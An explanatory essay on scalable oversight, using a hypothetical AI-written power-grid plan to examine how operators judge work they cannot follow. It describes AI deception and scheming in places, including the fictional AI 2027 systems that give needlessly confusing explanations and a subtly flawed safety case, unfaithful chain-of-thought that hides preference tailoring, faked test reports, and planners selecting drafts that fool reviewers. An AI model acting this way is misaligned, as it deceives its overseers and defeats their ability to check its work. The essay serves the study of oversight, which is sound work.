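# Judging an AI system's plan when its operators cannot fully understand it

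## What position are operators in when they must approve a plan they cannot follow?

Operators who judge an AI system's plan must decide whether to act on technical work whose subject they understand less well than the system does. People normally check a plan by reading it, following the reasoning and looking for mistakes, but this fails when the plan is too long or too difficult. Operators can ask for an explanation, but it comes from the same system whose work is in question. AI researchers treat this problem as part of *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise systems whose output they cannot reliably evaluate on their own.

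A power company that runs a regional grid, for example, might ask an AI system, the *planner*, for a plan to replace its old control software. This software reads measurements from the substations, opens and closes breakers, and keeps supply matched to demand second by second. The planner returns a 600-page plan covering the design of the new software, the order in which substations switch over, and the procedure for going back if something fails. The plan comes with a list of 1,000 requirements, such as how quickly a breaker must open after a fault, and a statement that the plan meets all of them. The *operators*, the people at the company who must decide whether to approve it, have two weeks. They know their grid well and some of them write software, but between them they can follow perhaps a tenth of the plan. They may ask the planner for an *explanation*, meaning any account of why the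 plan is sound, or for a *summary*, a shortened and simplified account written for them. A region may lose power if they approve a bad plan, but rejecting a good one leaves them with an ageing system that will eventually fail.

In 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, in OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, described a hypothetical future model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, and warned that humans could not reliably supervise it. In July 2026, Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, was moved from one programming language to another. One engineer monitored some 64 copies of the AI model Claude as they translated about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. The final change added just over a million lines, which nobody read in full before approving them. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using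 Copilot*, reported a rewrite of 800,000 lines. One engineer, supported by a team, drove most of that work in about three and a half months, according to Engineer's Codex (2026) in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*. Both projects translated existing programs, so the results were easier to judge than the code Burns and colleagues had in mind.

### Three ways of not understanding

Operators who "cannot follow" a plan may be short of time, of training or of concepts, and each shortage has its own cure.

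Much of the difficulty with the grid plan is its length. An operator who works eight hours a day for ten working days has less than five minutes for each of the 1,000 requirements, and no time left to check how they interact. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Operators can also stop paying attention before they run out of time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) uses the term *approval fatigue* for when people answer one permission request after another and stop looking closely at what they permit. More readers would help the power company, up to a point. Ten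 engineers could take 60 pages each, but none of them would read both page 40 and page 410, so they could miss a fault that depends on both.

Operators could not follow other pages of the plan even if they had a year. A proof that the new software keeps the grid stable when measurements arrive late takes control theory, and an operator without it can read every line without understanding the proof. *Update Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI systems whose answers change between versions, describes the same problem. Information can be available and technically adequate but still too detailed, abstract or technical for the person who has to use it. Giving operators another month would not help if they lack control theory, so the company needs a reader with the right training. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) recounts a similar distinction in Jenna Burrell's work on opaque algorithms.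 She separated technical illiteracy from deliberate secrecy and from the opacity of machine learning at scale, because different causes call for different remedies.

The hardest pages use concepts that no human reader has. Suppose the planner isolates faults by sorting the grid's states into groups that it found in simulations and that no engineer has named. Hiring a control theorist would not help the operators understand those groups. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that humans and machines categorize the world differently, so some machine concepts have no human counterpart. Its example is the 37th move of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players and AlphaGo won the game, but according to the paper, the general idea behind the move has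 still not been explained.

People can sometimes learn a concept they lack from an AI system. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the internals of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, for concepts that appeared in its games but not in human ones. They kept those that a second AI program could learn and picked out chess positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters tried the positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and afterwards found more of those moves in new positions. The evidence is encouraging but narrow, since the grandmasters were among the best players in the world and chess makes it easy to check which move is better. Hewitt and colleagues also concede that ordinary words may be able to describe any concept, though the description would be long and cumbersome. Operators with only two weeks would then have too many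 pages to read.

All three shortages can occur in one chapter of the grid plan, and they look much alike to the operators. If the planner tells the operators that a chapter is too hard for them to understand, they have no direct way to tell whether it is too hard for everyone, too hard for people without a certain degree, or just badly written.

### Three questions about a plan

Burns and colleagues wrote that the supervisors of their hypothetical million lines of code would need to know whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether it is dangerous to run, and whether the model answers questions about it honestly. The grid operators face slightly more general versions of these questions.

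**Will it work?** The 1,000 requirements are meant to spell out what counts as working. If breakers open in time, load stays balanced and the switchover finishes on schedule, the plan does what the company wanted.

**Does it have effects nobody asked for?** No list of requirements can cover all such effects, because people write requirements for the effects they have thought of. In the Bun rewrite, Sumner merged the new code only after it had passed the whole existing test suite, but 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and now did not) still came to light. One came from a placeholder value that cut the number of file names the program could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects ran into the new limit. Sumner's team fixed all 19. Engineer's Codex says more generally that AI agents miss the hidden behaviour of an old system when they replace it. A grid's old control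 software may well delay one breaker by a fraction of a second for a reason that an engineer once knew and never wrote down.

**Is the planner's account of the plan honest?** Burns and colleagues call a model honest when it reports what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. The planner could honestly state that its plan meets all 1,000 requirements and be wrong. It could also dishonestly report that software passed a test that the planner never ran, even if the software would have passed. Bodkin and colleagues write that researchers who lose track of what their AI systems produce are less likely to catch problems such as incomplete implementations and faked tests.

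A plan is *sound* if it works and causes no unrequested harm. An honest account of the plan from the AI doesn't change the plan itself, but the operators can read only a tenth of the plan, so they have to rely mostly on the account.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario published in April 2025, describes an Oversight Committee of executives and government officials that has to decide how far to trust an invented AI company's own systems. In one of the two endings, the staff ask a system named Agent-4 to explain its research. It pretends that the work is too complicated for humans and gives needlessly confusing explanations, though a note adds that some of the work really is too complicated. Its successor, Agent-5, then delights the committee with a safety case that is extremely convincing but subtly flawed. The case includes a tool for inspecting a model's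 thoughts that gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that the thoughts are harmless. In the happier ending, the safety argument seems to hold up and the tests look good, but AI systems wrote most of both, and the staff cannot tell whether they have missed something. The scenario clearly describes what the grid operators would have to rule out, although it is not evidence about real systems.

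### What the operators can do

The operators can combine most of the following within their two weeks.

- Approve the plan.
- Reject it and keep the old software.
- Ask the planner for an explanation, of the whole plan or of a chapter that worries them.
- Ask for a summary short enough for all of them to read.
- Ask for a simpler plan, one they could follow further, even if it performs less well.
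- Consult someone else, whether an outside engineer or a different AI system.
- Try part of it, in a simulator or at a single substation.

Many real approval procedures offer only the first two. As *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) points out, a person who understands nothing about an AI system's output can satisfy a procedure that requires only a yes or a no. The paper objects to approving work whose grounds nobody could retrieve. It accepts short answers, since someone who has read the reasoning and deliberated over it can still give a one-word approval. The grid operators' signature on the last day of the two weeks will look the same in either case, but the cases differ in what the operators found out beforehand.

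### How much a piece of evidence counts

Whatever the operators find out, they need some way to say how far it should move them. The standard measure is the *likelihood ratio*: how much more often a piece of evidence appears when a plan is sound than when it is flawed. Writing E for the evidence and P for probability,

likelihood ratio = P(E if the plan is sound) ÷ P(E if the plan is flawed)

Bayes' rule, the basic rule of probability for revising a belief, then takes a simple form when the belief is expressed as odds:

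odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose the operators judge from past projects that four in five plans of this sort are sound, which is odds of 4 to 1. They run the new software at one substation for a weekend, and it works without a fault. Suppose also that a sound plan would pass such a trial 90 percent of the time, since installation trouble can cause faults even when the plan is good, and that a flawed plan would pass 30 percent of the time, since the flaw may be in something the trial doesn't test. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 30, or 3. Multiplying the original odds by 3 gives 12 to 1, so the probability that the plan is sound rises from 80 percent to about 92 percent.

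If the trial had failed, the ratio would have been 10 ÷ 70, or one seventh. The odds would have dropped to 4 to 7, a probability of about 36 percent. With these invented but not unrealistic numbers, the operators learn a good deal more from a failure than from a success.

At odds of 12 to 1 that a plan is sound, operators who approve it will be wrong about one time in thirteen. Approving an unsound plan is a *false acceptance*, and whether one in thirteen is tolerable depends on how much harm a blackout would cause.

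People forget the bottom half of the ratio, which is how often a bad plan would come with the same evidence. If the planner's flawed plans look as tidy, detailed and confident as its good ones, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Operators need to estimate how often that happens, which is hard when they have seldom seen the planner's bad plans.

Operators can multiply the ratios from several pieces of evidence, but each new ratio has to take into account what they already know. Suppose the only flaw worth fearing appears under heavy winter load. A flawed plan that ran through one mild weekend will almost certainly run through the next, just as a sound plan will. The ratio for a second quiet weekend at the same substation is therefore close to 1, and the odds stay near 12 to 1 instead of tripling again to 36 to 1. To learn more, the operators would have to run the trial in January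 or simulate the winter load.

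## Is a plan easier to check than to make?

The grid operators could not have written the 600-page plan, but they may still be able to judge it. People often recognise good work that they could not have done themselves. If this holds for plans made by AI, operators can be much less capable than the planner and still catch its mistakes. AI researchers have argued since at least 2022 about how far it holds.

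### The case for checking

Computer scientists have a precise version of this idea. Suppose the grid has 40 substations and the company wants to switch all of them to the new software over three weekends. Two substations joined by a line must never switch on the same weekend, so that a failure at one leaves its neighbours on the old software. There are 3^40 ways to assign the weekends, or about 12 billion billion, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need almost four centuries to try them all. An operator can check a finished schedule in a few minutes by going down the list of lines and confirming that the two substations on each line switch on different weekends.

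The question "is there a schedule that works?" belongs to a class of problems called *NP*. These are yes-or-no problems where every "yes" comes with evidence, here the schedule, that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Clever methods find schedules for small grids quickly, but most computer scientists believe that no method stays fast for every grid as grids get larger. If they are right, solutions to some problems will remain easy to check but hard to find, however good computers become. Only "yes" answers are guaranteed to come with evidence that can be checked quickly, so if the planner reports that no three-weekend schedule exists, it may have no short evidence to give the operators.

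Paul Christiano, who founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, relied more on ordinary experience. He argued in 2022 that checking is much easier than making in nearly every area of research and development. It is easier to recognise a good computer science paper than to write one, to confirm that general relativity explains the observations than to invent it, and to test a finished chip than to build it. He also thought software is easier to check than to write, provided the reviewer can use the program, get clear explanations of what the programmer did, and ask for good tests. The grid operators can run the software at one substation, but the planner would supply the explanations and most of the tests.

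Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, built a research strategy on the same idea in his 2022 essay "A minimal viable product for alignment". *Alignment* is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Leike proposed an AI system just good enough to do this research, with people judging its proposals. In the exchange that followed, he pointed out that if people can't tell good proposals from bad ones, they are in trouble even without AI, because no researcher could convince the others that a good proposal was worth using. But a human researcher's proposal usually contains only honest mistakes, whereas an AI system might produce proposals whose mistakes are hard to see. Leike doubted that people working alone could always avoid accepting a bad proposal. He had more hope for people who use AI systems to help them find flaws.

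### When checking is the harder part

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth gave an example of something that is trivial to make but impossible, in general, to check. Anyone can write a program that *halts*, meaning that it finishes instead of running forever, such as one that prints a single word. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts. If someone had such a procedure, they could write a program that runs the procedure on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the answer, looping forever if the answer is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The answer would be wrong either way, so the procedure cannot exist.

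Even a short program can be hard to judge. In ten minutes, a student could write one that searches for positive whole numbers a, b and c, and a whole number n greater than 2, such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and stops if it finds them. Mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove that it would never stop.

Operators face a similar difficulty when they ask whether the grid software is safe, because the answer depends on every combination of load, weather and faults. Once somebody points out a bad combination, the operators can easily confirm it by running it in a simulator. Christiano similarly argued that it is very hard to tell whether code has a security hole but usually easy to confirm a correct report of one, so AI systems could look for the holes and people could confirm them. However, even if the operators confirm and repair a hundred problems, they still don't know whether there is another.

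Experts can miss a flaw for years even when nobody is hiding it. The weekend schedule is a version of the problem of colouring a map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any flat map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a mistake. Others could see the mistake once Heawood had pointed it out, as Christiano would expect. But a power company that approved a plan because of such a proof could have been running the software for a decade before anyone found the mistake.

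Wentworth's broader objection is that people often don't know what to look for. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he wrote that if he researched almost any object in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would usually find a flaw he had never noticed and would have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers overlook, and he expects research delegated to AI to be bad for the same reason. He also described a product with 100 parts, each made by a different worker, that fails if any one part is wrong. If the company launches it once and it fails, the worker who made one connector still can't tell whether the connector was to blame. A plan with 1,000 requirements could fail in the same way.

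Readers of Wentworth's post disagreed with parts of this. One had found that most popular products, when studied closely, have clever features that a buyer wouldn't notice. Another agreed with Wentworth that choosing the best refrigerator is not in NP, but disputed the reason. NP is a class of precisely stated problems, and nobody can write down exactly what makes a refrigerator best for someone. NP offers the operators limited reassurance for the same reason, since they have an exact test for the weekend schedule but not for "a good control system for our region."

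Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took a more extreme position in his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", to which Christiano was replying. He argued that if an AI's output is powerful enough to stop anyone in the world from building a dangerous AI system, people cannot check it before they use it. He reasoned that such an output would work only because the AI had figured out things about the world that people didn't know, so people could not use their own knowledge to predict everything the output would do. If they could, in his view, the AI would have to be weaker than they are in the relevant field.

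The schedule shows that this does not hold for every useful output. The operators learn something new from it, and they can check it in minutes because everything that matters about it is in the list of lines. Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger for plans that act on parts of the world people understand poorly. It is therefore stronger for some parts of the grid plan than for others. Most of the code is useful because it saves years of labour, but the planner's method for isolating faults uses groups of grid states that no engineer has named, and the operators have little knowledge of their own to check that method against.

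### Sending a plan back

Christiano responded to the halting example by saying that people don't need to judge every possible program. If they ask for a program that halts and get one they can't understand, they can reject it and ask for one that obviously halts. He compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is so close to six inches that checking it would take a precise instrument, the person can ask for a taller one. Leike similarly argued that reviewers of research proposals can be strict, because replacing a good proposal they reject takes only computing time.

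Engineers already work this way. Many websites don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code that web pages are written in, because it is hard to be sure that the code is harmless. They accept a simpler format that allows bold text and links but no programs. The grid operators could refuse the unnamed groups of states and ask the planner to isolate faults using rules their engineers know. The new plan might cut off more customers than necessary when a line fails, and the company would have to decide whether easier checking was worth that.

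Strict operators will still accept some flawed plans, because they reject only the plans they doubt. Suppose one draft in five is sound and simple enough for them to confirm, one in a hundred is flawed but convinces them, and they reject the rest. On average, they will review about five drafts for each one they accept. They will accept 20 sound drafts for every flawed one, so one accepted plan in 21 will be flawed.

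Now suppose the task is harder, and only one draft in a thousand is both sound and simple enough to confirm, while one in a hundred still fools the operators. They go through about 91 drafts before accepting one, and the one they accept is flawed ten times out of eleven. Operators should therefore be more suspicious of a plan that passes after 90 rejections than of one that passes after four. If no useful plan is checkable, as Yudkowsky believes of the most powerful outputs, then the only drafts that pass are those that fool the operators, and their only safe choice is to stop asking and keep the old software.

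### Choosing the plan that looks best

The planner might also discard drafts before the operators see any. Suppose it writes 1,000 drafts, 800 sound and 200 flawed. Sound drafts usually have something awkward in them, such as a high cost or a night when one town has no backup supply, because they have to work on the real grid. Only 8 of the sound drafts look spotless to the operators. Of the flawed drafts, 190 have problems the operators would notice. The other 10 also look spotless, because their flaws are only in pages the operators can't follow.

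If the operators received one of the 1,000 drafts at random, it would have an 80 percent chance of being sound. If the planner instead submits one of the 18 that look spotless, the chance falls to 44 percent, because only 8 of those are sound. A sound draft is one fifth as likely to look spotless as a flawed one (1 percent against 5 percent). The operators read as well as before, but the selection has removed every draft with a flaw they could see and left some with flaws they couldn't. Reading the plan again won't help them unless they learn something new in between. The number of drafts also matters, since a planner that wrote only ten would have about a one in six chance of finding one that looked spotless.

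Wentworth made a more general version of this argument in the exchange over Leike's essay. He argued that of all possible ten-page documents, vastly fewer would be good proposals that also look good to a given reader than would merely look good, because being good is a further and complicated condition. Christiano objected that the same count would apply to documents written by people, and that human work which looks good is often good. Wentworth answered that human authors know how they arrived at a proposal and can trust the process as well as the result, while an AI system's process may be very different from ours. The counting argument applies much better to a planner that searches for whatever document will win approval than to one that works on the grid and then writes up what it found.

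Christiano agreed that fooling a short review is easier than passing it with good work. But he thought that good work soon becomes the easier way to pass if the review is long and includes well-informed critics who look for holes. The invented numbers show how this could happen. If a control theorist joins the operators and catches nine of the ten hidden flaws, eight sound drafts and one flawed draft still look spotless. A plan chosen from those nine has an 89 percent chance of being sound, which is better than the chance for a draft picked at random.

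Similar selection happens when developers train an AI system. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the alignment research organisation Resolution, said in a 2026 interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours that a program trained to play the board game Go against an opponent of fixed strength learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses, and then loses badly to a stronger one. If developers trained the planner on human approval, it may have learned what convinces people before it wrote its first draft for the grid. The operators couldn't undo that by picking a draft at random.

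### Which claims the operators can check

Operators can check some parts of a plan far more easily than others. In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether people could safely hand alignment research over to AI, and separated work that people can test by experiment, work that they can check by formal methods such as mathematical proof, and conceptual work, which they can judge only by thinking about it. He considered conceptual work the hardest to evaluate. Twelve claims from the grid plan, sorted the same way, look like this:

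| Claim in the plan | Kind of work | How the operators could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Breakers open within 50 milliseconds of a fault | Experiment | Trip a breaker on a test bench and time it |
| The backup computer takes over if the main one loses power | Experiment | Unplug the main one |
| Staff can return to the old software within ten minutes | Experiment | Hold a rehearsal |
| One substation can run for a week without losing a measurement | Experiment | Run it for a week |
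| The software would have kept supply and demand matched last January | Experiment | Replay the records in a simulator |
| No two connected substations switch on the same weekend | Formal | Go down the list of lines |
| The software never closes a breaker on a line marked as under repair | Formal | Have a computer check a proof about the code |
| Two substations never wait for each other's messages forever | Formal | Have a computer check a proof about the message rules |
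| The grid stays stable if measurements arrive 200 milliseconds late | Formal | Check a proof from the grid's equations |
| The 1,000 requirements cover everything the company needs | Conceptual | Discuss what could be missing |
| The simulator includes the kinds of fault that the grid will meet | Conceptual | Compare it with past faults and argue about new ones |
| The worst realistic failure would black out one town | Conceptual | Try to think of a worse one |

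Only three of the twelve claims are conceptual, but many of the others depend on them. A breaker that opens in 50 milliseconds is reassuring only if that is fast enough. The replay of last January shows little about a kind of storm the simulator leaves out, and the stability proof applies to the real grid only as far as the equations describe it. Operators who checked the first nine claims perfectly could still approve a bad plan if one of the last three was wrong.

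People may not need to understand the work at all to check its formal claims. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs, although apparently no human had understood the proof yet. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Resolution is betting on theory partly because AI systems make faster progress on work that a machine can check. But somebody still has to make the conceptual judgement of whether a theorem about a simplified model applies to real AI systems.

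### Yudkowsky and Irving in 2026

Yudkowsky and Irving debated the oversight of more capable AI systems for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript*, by the LessWrong forum member gustaf (2026), they began by surveying their disagreements. Each stated beliefs that the other might reject, and they used the height of a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky, who went first, said he expected the alignment of superintelligent systems to be beyond the reach of current human institutions, or of anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. They later argued about Resolution's strategy and scalable oversight in depth.

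Irving is more hopeful than Yudkowsky about what people can achieve, but he has little confidence in current methods. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody can yet prove, even in a simplified mathematical setting, that any current method of scalable oversight would keep working for superintelligent systems. One obstacle is that a system may be good at finding evidence for a claim but bad at finding evidence against it, so a false claim is accepted because nothing refutes it. Resolution is trying several lines of research because he doesn't know which will succeed. He thinks AI companies should already have slowed down.

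Christiano has similar doubts about current methods. According to Patel's (2026) summary of their interview, *Paul Christiano*, he thinks better graders, the systems that score an AI's work during training, will help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. This is consistent with his 2022 argument, because checking can be much easier than making and still be too hard for the people who must do it.

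## How much does the planner's explanation show about whether its plan is sound?

Operators who cannot check a chapter of the plan themselves usually ask the planner to explain it. Suppose the grid operators ask why the plan switches Northside first among the 40 substations. The planner replies that it compared the load records of every substation and chose Northside because it has the lowest winter demand, so a failure there would cut off the fewest customers.

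Part of this reply is an account of how the planner reached its choice, and part is an argument that the choice is right. Perhaps the planner found an old email in which the chief engineer suggested starting with Northside, followed the suggestion, and came up with a reason afterwards. Its account would then be *unfaithful*, meaning that it doesn't match how the planner reached its answer. The operators could still look up the winter demand and find that Northside is a good place to start. The planner could also faithfully describe a comparison it made using ten-year-old records, and Northside could still be the wrong choice.

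### Does written reasoning show how a model reached its answer?

Most leading models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Researchers usually test whether it is faithful by planting something that sways the model's answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the correct option always came first. The models then often chose the first option for a new question. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), their explanations never mentioned the order of the options, and the models gave detailed reasons for the first option even when it was wrong. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 on newer models trained to reason at length, adding hints such as "the answer is C". Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time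 and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives a lower figure for the same study, under 20 percent.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies ...*, tested influences closer to the chief engineer's email. They asked 15 models for views on questions such as whether a county board should vote to resettle Afghan refugees, and included a clue to the answer the user wanted. The clue was either in the user's message or in material the model had apparently fetched with a software tool. It was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw records, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model had to infer that preference. Among the answers that matched the preference, they counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

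All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the clue came through a tool than when it came in a message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for one model to 77 for another. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. Some answers may have matched the preference by coincidence, although Gema and colleagues left out cases where the model took a firm side without the clue. They tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the leading companies' closed models may do better or worse.

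The grid planner uses tools to read thousands of company documents, such as an engineer's email. If the email influenced the planner, the operators shouldn't count on seeing that in its reasoning.

These tests may understate how reliable written reasoning is for other purposes. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, but it may need to write down the steps of a long calculation to get the right answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, but also that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. The planner's reasoning is therefore probably a better guide to how it calculated the current in a fault than to why it prefers Northside.

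Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help the operators much. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI system would classify graphs with highlighted regions meant to show what each classification was based on. The researchers had designed the system, so they knew the true explanation and could control how closely the highlights matched it. When the highlights matched it perfectly, only some participants predicted well above chance. Some who predicted accurately still described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what the system was using.

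*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it helps a person check the answer. People often reach an answer by intuition and justify it later, and the justification can still be good. Faithfulness matters more when operators are judging whether the planner is honest or how far to trust its next plan.

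### Explanations make people agree more

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested how explanations affect people's decisions. They had 1,626 participants judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. An AI system about as accurate as the participants advised them. People did better with the AI's answer and stated confidence than alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their results further. On the beer reviews, people were right 89 percent of the time when they saw only the answer and confidence, and 88 percent when they also saw the main explanation. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

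Later experiments with language models had similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and people's decisions became no more accurate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People overruled wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 percent of the time with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

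If explanations make operators more likely to approve both sound and flawed plans, their approval can become weaker evidence that a plan is sound. Suppose operators approve 60 percent of sound plans and 40 percent of flawed ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If explanations raise both figures by ten points, to 70 and 50 percent, the ratio falls to 1.4.

### An experiment with problems that people could not solve

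In most of these experiments, participants could do the task fairly well without help. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't easily check the answer, which is closer to the grid operators' position. They recruited high school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from the AI model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

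The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the full reasoning that R1 had written before answering, and a third saw a second model's summary of that reasoning. A fourth group saw an explanation of why the answer was right, and the last saw arguments for and against it. A third model wrote the material for these last two groups after R1 had answered.

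That third model had instructions to explain why the answer was correct even when it was wrong. Every answer in the fourth group therefore came with a supporting explanation, so the presence of an explanation had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Any evidence of whether an answer was right had to come from how people judged the explanation's content. The likelihood ratio for a participant's approval measures that evidence by comparing how often people approved right answers with how often they approved wrong ones.

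| What participants saw | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Likelihood ratio of an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.7% | 1.13 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | 52.4% | 1.23 |
| Explanation of why it is right | 75.0% | 57.0% | 1.32 |
| Full reasoning | 76.0% | 53.0% | 1.43 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |

The approval rates for wrong answers are calculated from two of the paper's tables, which give the share of all answers and the share of right answers that people approved. Half of the answers were wrong, so the rate for wrong answers is twice the overall rate minus the rate for right answers. The paper also reports this rate directly, and its slightly different figures give ratios of 1.11, 1.29, 1.28, 1.39 and 1.44, in the same order.

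All of these ratios are low. The grid operators started with odds of 4 to 1 that the plan was sound, or a probability of 80 percent. If they judge as well as the participants who saw arguments on both sides, their approval raises the odds to about 5.8 to 1, or 85 percent. The weekend trial at one substation, with its ratio of 3, raised the probability from 80 to 92 percent. Ten operators who have all read the same explanation can't multiply their ratios together, because a passage that misleads one of them will probably mislead the others.

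A rejection can be stronger evidence than an approval. Participants who saw the full reasoning rejected 24 percent of right answers and 47 percent of wrong ones, a ratio of about one half. If the grid operators read the planner's full reasoning and reject the plan, the odds that it is sound fall from 4 to 1 to about 2 to 1, a probability of about 67 percent.

The paper's abstract describes reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations as "persuasive but not informative" and says that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. That claim is stronger than the results support. People who saw the full reasoning judged 60.4 percent of answers correctly, as did people who saw arguments on both sides. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who saw the full reasoning approved many more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones. After-the-fact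 explanations of why the answer was right fit the description better because they also raised approval of wrong answers, but they raised approval of right answers more.

The samples are also too small to rank the explanations with much confidence. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers. Treating every judgement as independent gives a rough 95 percent range for the likelihood ratio of 1.1 to 1.9 with arguments on both sides and 0.9 to 1.4 with the answer alone. However, Palod and colleagues found that people who saw both sides judged significantly better than people who saw only the answer, and accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the supporting case. One model wrote both sides, so the experiment does not test separate AI systems arguing against each other.

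The participants who said they had no idea how to solve a given problem are the most like an operator reading a proof in control theory. They judged 47 percent of answers correctly with only the answer, 51 percent with a supporting explanation, 57 percent with either a summary or both sides, and 59 percent with the full reasoning. Explanations seem to have helped them, although these subgroups are smaller still.

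Participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83 percent of the supporting explanations, the highest share for any type, and only 56.5 percent of the full reasoning. But a different model wrote the supporting explanations after seeing only the problem and the answer, so they could not have shown R1's thinking.

When people found the full reasoning unhelpful, the answer was usually wrong. They approved only 36 percent of these answers, so 67 percent of their judgments were correct. When they found the reasoning helpful, they approved 87 percent of the answers, and 56 percent of their judgments were correct. Operators who get lost in the planner's reasoning may lack training, but they also have reason to suspect the plan.

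Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that step-by-step reasoning looks so much like human thought that people defer to it too easily. They recommend actively discouraging people from asking models for reasons. The 87 percent approval rate shows why they worry. But people who saw R1's full reasoning did better overall than people who saw no reasons, so withholding the reasoning would probably have made their judgements worse.

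### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. In their example, if an AI system says only that a maze has a way through, a person who doesn't trust it has to solve the maze. If the system also draws the path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Like the weekend schedule for the substations, the path is hard to find but easy to check.

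Most explanations in the experiments that Fok and Weld reviewed didn't let people verify the AI's answer. Some, for example, highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's verdict on a review. Such highlights can accurately show what influenced the AI even when the verdict is wrong, because the AI may have given little weight to the decisive sentence. Fok and Weld listed 29 tests of explanations and asked whether a person and the AI together did better than either did alone. The pair did better in all five tests where the explanation let people verify the answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. However, the results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations let people verify the answer.

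In a newer test, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (*The Persuasion Paradox*, 2026) gave 100 students visual puzzles, each a three-by-three grid of shapes with the last panel missing. The AI system's answer was wrong on four puzzles out of ten. Students who also saw its written explanation rejected the wrong answer and found the right one 16.2 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for students who instead saw the probability the system gave each option. In a smaller study with similar puzzles, 27 students answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37 to 50 percent after they saw the AI's answer and was 49 percent after the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

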